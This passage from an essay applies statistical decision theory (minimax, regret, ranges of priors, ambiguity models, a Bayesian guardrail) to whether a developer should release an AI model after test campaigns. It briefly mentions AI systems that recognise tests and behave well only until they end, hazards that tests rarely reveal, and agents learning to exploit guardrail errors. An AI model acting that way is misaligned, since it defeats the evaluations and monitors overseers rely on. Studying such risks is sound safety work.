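Randomising can lower the worst-case risk a little further. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, explain why with the game of matching pennies. A player who always shows the same side of the coin can lose every round, whereas one who chooses at random breaks even on average against any fixed choice by the opponent. Suppose that the developer uses the tolerant rule with probability t and the strict rule otherwise. The frequentist risk is then 0.271 − 0.243t if the model is acceptable and 0.1 + 2.7t if it is hazardous. As t rises, the first risk falls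 and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

- 0.271 − 0.243t = 0.1 + 2.7t
- t = 0.171/2.943, or about 0.058
- Both risks are then about 0.257.

The best mixture is therefore about 6% tolerant and 94% strict. The developer would release the model with a probability of 6% after exactly one success and otherwise follow the strict rule. A company would struggle to justify this to the public, and not randomising would raise the worst-case risk by only 0.014.

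With two hypotheses, solving one equation gives the mixture. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues note that finding an exact minimax solution is computationally hard in general, but their algorithm comes within any chosen margin of it when the decision maker has a fixed set of rules.

### The least favourable prior

The mixture has the same frequentist risk under both hypotheses, so its Bayes risk is 0.257 for every prior. MacTutor, an online archive on the history of mathematics, quotes an account that credits Wald's 1939 paper with a proof that a minimax rule has constant risk, a result that holds under certain conditions. For most priors, some other rule has a lower Bayes risk than the mixture:

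| Prior probability of hazard | Best rule | Its Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Tolerant | 0.056 |
| 5% | Tolerant | 0.167 |
| 8.3% | Tolerant, strict or any mixture of the two | 0.257 |
| 20% | Strict | 0.237 |
| 50% | Strict | 0.186 |
| 90% | Never release | 0.100 |

When the prior probability of hazard is 8.3%, no rule has an expected loss below 0.257. This is the least favourable prior, an idea that, according to MacTutor, also goes back to the 1939 paper. The most pessimistic prior would make the hazard certain, but the developer would then withhold the model and lose nothing. The best rule's expected loss is highest when the hazard is unlikely enough for release to be attractive but likely enough for mistakes to be a serious risk.

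The minimax mixture is therefore also a Bayes rule, for a prior of 8.3%. A developer who held that prior would have the same expected loss under either criterion. Without randomisation, the strict rule is the choice under both criteria for every prior from 8.3% to 87.9%. Outside that range the criteria disagree, and minimax is sometimes the less cautious. At a prior of 95%, three failed campaigns leave a hazard probability of about 2.5%, so a developer following the Bayes criterion would still withhold the model, while one following the strict rule would release it.

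The Bayes criterion uses a prior that expresses what somebody believes about the model, whereas the minimax prior, called the least favourable prior, follows from the losses and the tests. It is 1/101, or about 1%, without any test campaigns and 8.3% with three. A belief about the model should not change because someone has planned more tests, so the 8.3% is not an estimate of the hazard. A Bayesian will object that the developer is acting on a number that nobody believes. The defence is that when nobody knows how likely the hazard is, the developer is best protected by minimising the worst-case expected loss, and acting on this prior does that.

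### Catastrophic and irreversible losses

An average is most useful to someone who will face similar choices many times. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing with a certain $4. A cautious person might reasonably take the $4 if the choice comes only once. Over a long series, the flips will almost certainly average close to $5 each, so nearly everyone should prefer them. A developer whose mistakes are small and recoverable faces a situation like the long series. But after a catastrophe there may be no later releases to make up for it, and withdrawing the model cannot undo some harms.

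Buchak argues that a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. In one of Buchak's illustrations, a person squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. If an untested model has a 1% chance of being hazardous, this person treats the 99% chance of avoiding the loss of 100 as 0.99², or about 98%. Releasing the model then counts as a loss of 1.99 rather than 1, while withholding it still counts as a loss of almost exactly 1. This person would release an untested model only if its probability of being hazardous were at most about 0.5%, half the limit under the ordinary Bayes criterion.

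Buchak also argues that anyone deciding for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown should presume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. This seems right for an AI release, where many of the potential victims are strangers to the developer. But the presumption only justifies a stricter threshold for release, because good outcomes still count in Buchak's theory and a low enough probability of hazard still justifies release. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance is a better foundation for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities, and that it can support giving the worst case more attention without considering it alone.

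A Bayesian can also allow for permanence by choosing a larger L. So catastrophic stakes are a strong argument for caution under either criterion, but they favour minimax over Bayes risk only when the prior is also in doubt.

### A guarantee that does not depend on the developer's prior

The Bayes risk is an average of the frequentist risks, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A developer who follows the strict rule therefore has an expected loss of at most 0.271 under any prior. Outsiders who accept the losses and elicitation rates can check this figure without knowing the developer's prior.

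Under minimax, the developer's reported prior has no effect on the decision. This matters because the developer usually has a financial interest in releasing the model. Suppose an impartial observer would put the chance of hazard at 20%, but the developer reports 1% and so adopts the tolerant rule. By the observer's prior, the Bayes risk of that rule is 0.58, against 0.24 for the strict rule. The developer might be lying or just optimistic, and the results for a single model could hardly show which prior was right.

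Savage defended minimax on related grounds when he reviewed Wald's book in 1951. According to Giocoli, he thought an individual never needs the criterion, because they always have some beliefs about which possibility is true. But members of a group that must act together may have different beliefs, with no good reason to give one member's priority. A release decision often involves such a group. Engineers, executives and government officials may have very different priors, but they can all verify the same limit on expected loss.

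The guarantee also depends on the losses and the test success rate, which a developer can distort too. If the developer counts only its own losses and uses an L of 5, the tolerant rule becomes the minimax choice, with a worst-case risk of 0.14. If a campaign against a hazardous model really succeeds only half the time, the strict rule lets such a model through with a probability of 12.5%, and the rule's frequentist risk is 12.5 instead of 0.1. Minimax protects the public from a self-serving prior, but someone independent would still have to set the losses and check the tests.

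### Conditions for a worst-case rule

Philosophers and lawyers usually discuss this criterion in terms of gains and call it maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. John Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice, regarded it as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's three conditions into a precautionary principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) and added a fourth. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists them roughly as follows:

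1. Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The first condition often seems to hold for a new model, for example when a company can say only that it "cannot rule out" a capability. But Sunstein thinks that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can usually give a range. A range may be enough to choose a rule under the Bayes criterion, as long as it does not cross a boundary such as 8.3%.

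The second condition is the hardest to satisfy, and it depends on what users would have without the model. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it had already begun to release GPT-6 Astra, so users lost only the difference between the two. People would lose far more if a developer withheld the first model able to design a badly needed drug.

A credible chance of attacks on power grids or hospitals would satisfy the third condition, provided that withholding the model has no equally terrible outcome. If defenders need the same model to stop such attacks, releasing and withholding it may both lead to disaster. The fourth condition excludes dangers that are merely imaginable. Hopster reports that the philosopher Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement". Successful test campaigns would be good evidence that a danger is realistic.

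Gardiner's conditions thus fit a modest upgrade with a credible catastrophic capability much better than they fit a model with large benefits. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), however, argues that a collection of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single principle does.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general but describes four situations in which it is attractive. In the first, the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable. In the second, they are improbable but so bad that preventing them may still be worthwhile on average. The Bayes criterion can lead to the same decision in both situations, so they give no reason to abandon it. In the third, very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones, which a Bayesian can also take into account. Only the fourth, where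 nobody can assign probabilities, supports minimax as a separate criterion.

His 2024 article adds a test that needs no probabilities. Maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule does not sacrifice a great deal. In the running example, the worst cases are 100 and 1, and the benefit of releasing an acceptable model is only 1, so the test favours maximin. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. This is a powerful objection to stopping all AI development, but a weaker one to withholding a single model that has close substitutes.

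He also considers the objection that a rule with such conditions is trivial, since everyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. The running example shows that the choice is not always obvious, even when the loss from being cautious is small. At a prior of 5%, a Bayesian would adopt the tolerant rule, while someone using minimax would accept a much greater chance of withholding an acceptable model.

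### Minimax loss and minimax regret

Savage also called minimax "ultrapessimistic" when it considers only the worst outcome, because in some cases no amount of evidence would change the decision. The alternative is minimax regret, which minimizes the largest expected regret. Regret is the loss of an action minus the loss of the best action under the same hypothesis.

In the running example the two criteria agree, because the best action under each hypothesis has a loss of 0, so regret equals loss. They can disagree if some harm is unavoidable. Suppose that if the model is hazardous, rival models have the same capability and will cause a loss of 80 even if the developer withholds the model. Releasing it still brings the total loss to 100, so its marginal risk is 20. The other losses stay the same.

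| Decision rule | Expected loss if acceptable | Expected loss if hazardous | Expected regret if acceptable | Expected regret if hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 1 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict rule | 0.271 | 80.02 | 0.271 | 0.02 |
| Tolerant rule | 0.028 | 80.56 | 0.028 | 0.56 |

Never releasing has the lowest worst-case loss, at 80. Any rule that might release a hazardous model, however small the chance, raises that figure, so even a thousand test campaigns would make no difference. This is the kind of case Savage had in mind. The strict rule has the lowest worst-case regret of the five rules, at 0.271. A developer who minimises maximum regret ignores the harm that will happen anyway and still uses the tests.

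Manski prefers minimax regret to maximin. In common problems where a planner uses trial data to choose between treatments, he finds that maximin ignores the data, while minimax regret leads to something close to choosing the treatment with the better average result. He also argues that maximum regret is a useful measure because it is the furthest a rule can fall short of the best possible decision. With Aleksey Tetenov, he compared the simple rule of choosing the more successful treatment with a conventional test at the 5% level. For trials with 145 patients per treatment, the maximum regret, measured as a loss in the probability of a successful outcome, was 0.01 for the simple rule and 0.05 for the test.

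Minimising the maximum regret can favour the choice that looks less cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that may be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, prove unnecessary or fail, and would harm land animals in any case. Hansson puts the loss of the lake at 12 and the harm to animals at 5. The worst-case loss is 17 for treatment and 12 for doing nothing, so maximin favours doing nothing. But the maximum regret is 5 for treatment and 7 for doing nothing, so regret favours treatment. Hansson considers maximin the truly precautionary criterion because it avoids the worst outcome, while other writers favour regret because it counts lost benefits. Regret seems the better measure for an AI release, since a developer is deciding only about the harm that its own action can change.

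It has an awkward property, though. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that removing an option nobody would choose can change which of the others has the lowest maximum regret. Suppose that a developer has three options with these losses:

| Action | Model is acceptable | Model is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 13 | 0 |
| Release to trusted users | 5 | 10 |
| Release to everyone | 0 | 30 |

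The maximum regret is 13 for withholding the model, 10 for releasing it to trusted users and 30 for general release, so under minimax regret the developer should release it to trusted users. If a law then forbids general release, the lowest available loss for an acceptable model rises from 0 to 5. The maximum regret of withholding falls to 8, while that of releasing to trusted users remains 10, so the developer should now withhold the model. Manski replies that this inconsistency matters only if it reduces welfare, and that it never forces anyone to choose a dominated option. That is a fair answer for a single decision, but a regulator might still worry that a company could change the recommendation by adding an extreme option to its list.

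### Remote possibilities, paralysis and the list of hypotheses

The economist John Harsanyi argued against Rawls in 1975 that maximin lets very unlikely possibilities control a decision. Sunstein discusses the related charge that only someone infinitely averse to risk would use the rule. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome, while the other is certain to be very bad or just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second. Sunstein answers that the example includes probabilities, whereas the argument for maximin assumes there are none. He concedes that the objection can succeed when people know the probability lies within a low range.

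The running example supports the concession. Minimax averages over test results, but even a very unlikely hypothesis can determine the decision. Harsanyi's objection would be decisive if there were good evidence that only one model in a million was hazardous, because releasing every model untested would then have a Bayes risk of 0.0001, compared with 0.271 for the strict rule.

Critics also say that worst-case reasoning leads to paralysis, because every option has some terrible possible outcome. Minimax avoids complete paralysis by choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. It can still block every release when the tests are too weak for the stakes, but better evidence can change that. At L = 10,000, three campaigns are too few for minimax to permit release, but five are enough, because releasing only if all five fail has a worst-case risk of 0.41, compared with 1 for never releasing.

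Sunstein raises a more practical version of the problem. A society that faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend everything on preventing the first few and have nothing left for serious dangers it knows to be 90% likely. A regulator responsible for many hazards should take this seriously, but it has less force for one developer deciding about one model.

The most serious difficulty is that worst-case risk depends on which hypotheses are listed. Suppose that someone adds a concealed hazard, a dangerous capability that a campaign draws out only 10% of the time, which is also how often a campaign wrongly reports one in an acceptable model. The strict rule would release a model with the concealed hazard 72.9% of the time, so the rule's worst-case risk would rise from 0.271 to 72.9. Never releasing would then be the minimax choice among the five rules, and more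 campaigns of the same kind would not help, because they cannot distinguish the concealed hazard from an acceptable model. A Bayesian who gave the concealed hazard a probability of 0.1% and the ordinary hazard a probability of 10% would still choose the strict rule.

Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reports a similar criticism of minimax regret in economics, that its worst cases are sometimes implausible. He suggests reconsidering the worst case after the data arrive and including only the possibilities they have not ruled out. That would not help here, because any number of successful campaigns is possible under each of the three hypotheses.

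Defenders can reply that a Bayesian also needs a list of hypotheses and can also leave an important one off it. Dominitz and Manski use "incredible certitude" for strong beliefs that lack a credible basis, and "nihilist" for a decision maker who disregards credible information and treats far too much as possible. Both errors can mislead a Bayesian, but the second does more damage under minimax, where a far-fetched hypothesis counts as much as a likely one once it is listed. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic would exclude the far-fetched ones, but as Sunstein observes, dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already involves some judgement about its probability. A developer using minimax therefore still has to judge whether each hypothesis is likely enough to include, even without stating a prior.

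## Criteria for a prior that is only partly known

A developer may be sure that the chance of hazard is not 40% but unable to say whether it is 2% or 4%. To minimise the Bayes risk, they would have to state a more exact prior than they have, while using minimax would mean ignoring what they do know. Statisticians began to look for criteria between the two in the early 1950s, soon after Wald's book appeared.

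### A range of priors

Herbert Robbins proposed one such criterion in 1951. A year later I. J. Good argued that a minimax solution is reasonable as long as the decision maker considers only reasonable priors. The developer writes down a set of plausible priors, called Γ (gamma), and chooses the rule whose highest Bayes risk over that set is smallest:

choose δ to minimise the maximum of r(p, δ) over all p in Γ.

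The Γ-minimax criterion selects the decision rule that minimizes the largest Bayes risk over a set Γ of possible priors. If Γ contains a single prior, this is the Bayes rule for that prior, and if Γ contains every prior, it is the minimax rule.

In the running example, the Bayes risk of a rule is a straight line in p, running from the rule's frequentist risk under "acceptable" to its risk under "hazardous". The highest point of a straight line over a range is always at one end, so the developer needs only two calculations for each rule:

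| Range of priors | Highest Bayes risk, tolerant rule | Highest Bayes risk, strict rule | Γ-minimax choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 0.167 (at 5%) | 0.269 (at 1%) | Tolerant |
| 10% to 30% | 0.860 (at 30%) | 0.254 (at 10%) | Strict |
| 5% to 20% | 0.582 (at 20%) | 0.262 (at 5%) | 6% tolerant, 94% strict |

The other three rules do worse than both of these in every range. For the range from 5% to 20%, the best choice is the minimax mixture from the previous section, which has a Bayes risk of 0.257 under every prior. A developer who refuses to randomise should use the strict rule.

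Plotting the Bayes risk of the best rule for each prior explains the pattern. The curve rises from 0 at a prior of 0% to a peak of 0.257 at 8.3%, the least favourable prior, and falls back to 0 at 100%. It consists of five straight pieces, one for each undominated rule, and the slope decreases from each piece to the next. The curve is therefore concave with a single peak, so its highest point within any range of priors is at the prior in that range closest to 8.3%.

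The Γ-minimax rule is a Bayes rule for the prior in the range closest to 8.3%. If the range is 1% to 5%, that prior is 5%, where no rule has a Bayes risk below 0.167. The tolerant rule has that risk at 5% and a lower one everywhere else in the range, so no rule can have a lower maximum. If the range is 10% to 30%, the same reasoning shows that the strict rule is Γ-minimax, with its maximum at 10%. If 8.3% is inside the range, no rule can have a maximum below 0.257, and only the minimax mixture achieves it.

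Γ-minimax therefore does not require assuming the most alarming prior in the range. A developer whose range is 10% to 30% acts on 10%, the most optimistic figure. A developer whose range is 80% to 95% should follow the strict rule, even though never releasing has the lower Bayes risk at 95%.

Oddly, a range of 8% to 9% leads to the same mixture as complete ignorance. This does little harm, since the strict and tolerant rules have nearly equal Bayes risks at those priors. But with a wide range such as 1% to 60%, the criterion makes no use of what the developer knows.

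With many hypotheses, nobody can read the answer from a graph. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues use an algorithm that starts with equal weights on all the candidate rules. In each round, it finds the possibility under which the current mixture of rules does worst and reduces the weights of the rules that do badly there. The average of the mixtures over all the rounds is the approximate solution. Solving a minimax regret problem with 500 candidate rules took about 30 seconds on a personal computer.

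They also apply the algorithm to a set of priors that is not a simple range. In their example, a policymaker has a prior for a policy's effect in an experiment, but allows any prior for the difference between that effect and the effect elsewhere, provided the difference stays within a fixed limit. An AI developer could describe its knowledge in a similar way, with a prior for how the model behaves in tests and only a limit on how much its behaviour might differ with users.

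### A single prior that may be wrong

Some developers would rather give one number and admit that it might be worthless. Suppose that the developer's best estimate is 2%. The developer trusts this estimate with weight 1 − ε and allows any prior at all for the remaining weight ε. The set of priors is then

Γ = {(1 − ε) × 2% + ε × q, where q is any probability from 0 to 1}.

Statisticians call this an ε-contamination class and associate it with Peter Huber, who worked on methods that tolerate errors in their assumptions. At ε = 10%, the class contains every prior from 1.8% to 11.8%.

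The highest Bayes risk of a rule over this set has a simple form. In the worst case, q puts all its weight on the hypothesis under which the rule does worst, so the highest Bayes risk is

(1 − ε) × r(2%, δ) + ε × M(δ).

This is a weighted average of the Bayes risk and the worst-case risk, with the developer's distrust of the prior as the weight on the worst case. For the two main rules:

- The tolerant rule has a Bayes risk of 0.083 at 2% and a worst-case risk of 2.8, which gives 0.083 + 2.717ε.
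- The strict rule has a Bayes risk of 0.268 at 2% and a worst-case risk of 0.271, which gives 0.268 + 0.003ε.
- The two are equal when ε is about 0.184/2.713, or 6.8%.

The strict rule is therefore better than the tolerant one once ε exceeds about 6.8%. A developer willing to randomise should switch from the tolerant rule to the minimax mixture at a slightly lower ε, about 6.4%, because that is where the set of priors first includes 8.3%.

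A fairly small doubt is enough to change the decision here because the estimate is so low. There is much more room above 2% than below it, so contamination raises the top of the range far more than it lowers the bottom. Doubt would not change the decision if the developer's best estimate were as high as 20%, because the developer would then prefer the strict rule to the tolerant one at every value of ε.

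### A limit on the worst-case risk

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed to keep the single prior and add a safeguard. The decision maker considers only those rules whose worst-case risk exceeds the minimax risk by no more than a chosen amount. Among them, the decision maker picks the one with the lowest Bayes risk under a prior guessed from past experience. The result is a restricted Bayes rule:

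minimise r(p, δ), subject to M(δ) ≤ c.

Suppose again that the prior is 2%, and that the developer accepts a worst-case risk of at most 1. The tolerant rule has the lowest Bayes risk for this prior, but its worst-case risk of 2.8 is too high. The developer can lower the worst-case risk by choosing randomly between the tolerant and strict rules. If the developer uses the tolerant rule with probability t, the frequentist risk under "hazardous" is 0.1 + 2.7t, which equals 1 when t is one third. The lowest Bayes risk within the limit therefore comes from using the tolerant rule with probability one third and the strict rule with probability two thirds. The developer would then release the model after no successes, release it with probability one third after exactly one, and withhold it after two or three.

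| Rule | Bayes risk at a prior of 2% | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | 0.083 | 2.8 |
| One third tolerant, two thirds strict | 0.206 | 1 |
| Minimax mixture | 0.257 | 0.257 |
| Strict | 0.268 | 0.271 |

If the 2% is right, the limit raises the developer's expected loss by 0.123 units. It lowers the expected loss if the model is hazardous from 2.8 to 1. Without randomising, a developer with any limit from 0.271 up to just under 2.8 would have to use the strict rule.

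Contamination and a limit give closely related results. When ε is about 6.4%, the tolerant rule, the minimax mixture and every mixture between them, including the one-third mixture, have the same highest Bayes risk under contamination. The tolerant rule is best if ε is slightly lower, and the minimax mixture is best if it is slightly higher. With a limit, the developer can choose any mixture between the two.

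The limit also allows two parties to share the decision. A regulator could set the maximum worst-case risk, which requires judging losses but not this particular model, and the developer could supply the prior. If the developer understated the prior probability of hazard, the damage would be smaller than under the tolerant rule. For an observer who puts the chance of hazard at 20%, the one-third mixture has a Bayes risk of 0.35, compared with 0.58 for the tolerant rule.

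### Preferences that fit a set of priors

The criteria so far are rules for choosing, and a follower of Savage will ask why a reasonable person should adopt any of them. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; final version 1989) gives an answer in the form of axioms. It starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. People who can win $100 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn are often indifferent between black and red within each urn, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B.

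No single probability fits these preferences. If someone thought black had a 50% chance in urn B, the bets on the two urns would be equally good. With any other probability, one of the bets on urn B would be better than both bets on urn A. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people who have too little information about urn B to form one prior consider several, and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility. For example, if someone thinks urn B has between 30 and 70 black balls, the lowest chance of winning either bet on it is 30%, compared with 50% for urn A.

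The main change to the usual axioms concerns hedging. Under the classical independence axiom, if a person prefers one act to another, mixing each with the same third act, at the same probability, must not reverse the preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has the same result in every state of the world. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either.

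Urn B shows why someone might want these changes. A person who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the unknown mixture no longer matters. Under classical independence, a person indifferent between the two colours could not prefer the toss to betting on either one directly. The minimax mixture of the strict and tolerant rules hedges in the same way, since its frequentist risk is the same whether the model is acceptable or hazardous.

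Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person satisfies their axioms exactly when that person ranks acts by the lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors (convex means that the set includes every mixture of its members). Unless the person is indifferent between all acts, their preferences determine the set uniquely. With losses in place of utilities, ranking acts this way is the same calculation as Γ-minimax. Gilboa and Schmeidler also connect the theorem with Wald's minimax criterion, which follows if the set contains every probability distribution possible in a statistical problem.

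This is a good reply to the charge that Γ-minimax is incoherent, but it doesn't show that a developer ought to dislike uncertainty about the prior, because that dislike is one of its axioms.

The dislike of uncertainty matters only when the better choice differs between priors in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the alternative's. The tolerant rule has the lowest Bayes risk under every prior from 1% to 5%, and the strict rule has the lowest under every prior from 10% to 30%. An ordinary Bayesian who accepted either range would therefore choose the same rule as someone using Γ-minimax. If the range is 5% to 20%, neither rule is better under every prior,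 so the choice depends on the attitude to uncertainty.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, developed a less extreme way to express that attitude. An earlier version of the paper, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), criticises the maxmin model for combining beliefs and attitudes in one set. If one person's set is wider than another's, the reason could be poorer information or greater caution. In the smooth model, the decision maker has a set of possible priors, a weight μ for how credible each one is, and a function φ that describes their attitude to not knowing which is right. With u for utility, the value of an act f is

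V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

The inner average is the expected utility under one prior π, and the outer average runs over the priors. If φ is a straight line, the person averages the expected utilities over the priors. If φ is concave, a loss in expected utility under some priors counts for more than an equal gain under others, so the person prefers acts that do about equally well under all of them. The maxmin model is the extreme case, with infinite aversion to uncertainty about the prior.

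Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager whose experts report different probabilities that a venture will succeed. Suppose that a developer consults two equally credible experts, who put the chance of hazard at 2% and 12%:

| Rule | Bayes risk at 2% | Bayes risk at 12% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | 0.083 | 0.361 | 0.222 |
| Strict | 0.268 | 0.250 | 0.259 |

A developer who averages chooses the tolerant rule. One who looks only at the worse column for each rule chooses the strict rule, because its risk there is 0.268, compared with 0.361 for the tolerant rule. The cases in between can be studied with φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), the form Klibanoff and colleagues derive for a constant degree of aversion, where x is the negative of the Bayes risk. With this φ, the choice changes from the tolerant rule to the strict rule when α reaches about 4.1.

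Nobody has a good way to decide whether a company's α should be 1 or 10, and the number depends on the units of loss. The smooth model's advantage is that an outsider can dispute the experts' credibility and the company's caution separately.

μ is harder to interpret in a release decision. The axioms of Klibanoff and colleagues involve bets on which prior is right. Such a bet could be settled if the prior were a real frequency, like the mixture of balls in an urn. The outcome for a single AI model can't settle it, because the model could turn out to be hazardous or acceptable whether the right prior was 2% or 12%. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, provide a foundation for the smooth model that does not start from such bets. They study a special case in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That would require a long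 series of comparable AI models, which the developer of a very new system does not have.

The economist Larry Epstein criticised the smooth model in 2010 with Ellsberg-style thought experiments. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply to Epstein, argues that the model handles these experiments naturally and that they show some of its strengths over maxmin. This dispute matters less for the choice between the strict and tolerant rules than the lack of any agreed value for α.

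### Cautious hypotheses that the data have not ruled out

The criteria so far start from a set of priors, or a single prior and a limit, that the developer chooses before testing. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start from one prior and use the data to decide which hypotheses to guard against. They intend the method for a guardrail, which checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm is too high. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that tests before release are only spot checks, and that an AI system might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. The same mathematics can apply to a release decision if one treats the release as the action.

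Bengio and colleagues describe a committee whose members have different theories about the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' forecasts of harm, the other members may outweigh the correct one. Acting on the highest forecast is safer, because the true probability of harm cannot exceed it. If the theories are not equally plausible, the committee can ignore those that the data have made very unlikely.

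To decide how unlikely is unlikely enough, Bengio and colleagues rely on the fact that misleading data can lower the posterior of the true hypothesis for a while, but probably not very far. The probability that the posterior ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ, where δ is here a small probability, not a decision rule. For example, if the true hypothesis has a prior of 2%, there is at most a 5% chance that its posterior ever drops below 0.1%. This holds for any amount of data, even if the observations are not independent.

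The method then has three steps:

1. Rank the hypotheses by their posteriors.
2. Keep each hypothesis whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the one in the smooth model.)
3. Find the highest probability of harm under any of the remaining hypotheses, and block the action if it exceeds a chosen limit.

If α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ this procedure never underestimates the true probability of harm. The procedure keeps only the most probable hypothesis when α = 1. As α approaches 0, it keeps every hypothesis that the data have not ruled out, and so approaches a pure worst-case criterion.

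Suppose that in the running example the prior is 2%, δ is 5%, and α is 0.09%, just below the required 0.1%. After three failed campaigns, the posterior probability of hazard is about 0.003%, so the developer can drop the hypothesis "hazardous" and release the model. After one success, it is about 0.23%, so the developer keeps the hypothesis and withholds the model. The method therefore leads to the strict rule. A developer minimising the Bayes risk with the same prior would use the tolerant rule, because 0.23% is well below the 1% threshold for release.

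Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. It uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. Given enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability of harm under that hypothesis. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and three campaigns may be far too few.

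Both versions were tested in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with uncertain rewards, for up to 25 turns. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the game "explodes" and ends, which represents harm. Across 10,000 games at each setting, a low α made the guardrail reject almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. A high α allowed frequent explosions. At middling values, the guardrail performed much like one that simply averaged over the posterior, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. For actions with a true 50% chance of harm, a guardrail with a high α usually underestimated that chance.

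So the experiment gives little reason to prefer cautious hypotheses to averaging. But the setting favoured averaging, because the simulation drew the true reward pattern from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. The experiment did not test a wrong prior, which is where the case for caution is strongest.

A limit on the chance of harm from each action can also be misleading over a long series of actions. Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. If each of 25 actions carried a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion would be about 93%. Risk accumulates in the same way when a developer applies a fixed limit to each of many releases.

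The most serious open problem is excessive caution. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still wrongly imply that safe actions are harmful. The concealed hazard from the previous section is an example, because a campaign is as likely to succeed against it as against an acceptable model. If its prior is 0.1%, its posterior is still about 0.1% after three failed campaigns. If α is 0.09%, the developer must keep this hypothesis and withhold the model, however many more campaigns fail. If α is 0.2%, the developer could drop the hypothesis after the same three failures, but would lose the 95% guarantee for the ordinary hazard as well.

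The guarantee also requires α to be small relative to the prior of the true hypothesis, which nobody can identify. If that prior is zero, as when the list of hypotheses omits the true one, there is no guarantee. The posterior can then concentrate on the hypotheses that best predict the data, and these may predict harm badly.

Four of the seven researchers now list an affiliation with LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop safer AI. Much of the remaining work is computational. A realistic system would have far too many hypotheses to check one by one, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors and search for cautious hypotheses. Bengio expects these estimates to improve as computing power grows, which could make the guardrail safer. The network would still make errors, and the agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit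 them.

### Judgement, inconsistent plans and averaging

Choosing a set of priors also requires judgement, and the set's limits can matter as much as a single prior would. If randomising is not an option, a developer with a range of 1% to 8% should use the tolerant rule, while one with a range of 1% to 9% should use the strict rule. Someone who cannot choose between 2% and 4% as a prior may find it no easier to choose between 8% and 9% as the top of a range. A company that wants to release its model can also report a conveniently low range.

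The exact limits of the range do not matter, though, if all of it clearly falls between two boundaries for the Bayes rules, such as 0.11% and 8.3%. If the evidence does not show which side of 8.3% the prior is on, a limit on the worst-case risk seems more useful, because it applies whatever the prior is.

A different problem appears when the test results arrive. With a single prior, the best plan before testing always prescribes the action that still looks best afterwards. With a set of priors, that can fail. Take a developer with a range of 1% to 8.5% who does not randomise. Before the tests, the tolerant rule has a highest Bayes risk of 0.264 and the strict rule has 0.269, so the developer plans to release the model after one success. Suppose that exactly one campaign then succeeds, and the developer updates every prior in the range:

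- The posterior probability of hazard is now between 0.11% and 1.02%.
- Releasing the model has an expected loss of up to 1.02.
- Withholding it has an expected loss of up to 0.999.

The developer would now rather withhold the model, contrary to the plan, even though the plan had allowed for this result. The preference changes because the probability of the result depends on the prior. The chance of exactly one success is 22.5% under a prior of 8.5% and 24.1% under a prior of 1%. This difference makes the losses under the higher prior count for slightly less before the tests, but not once the result is known.

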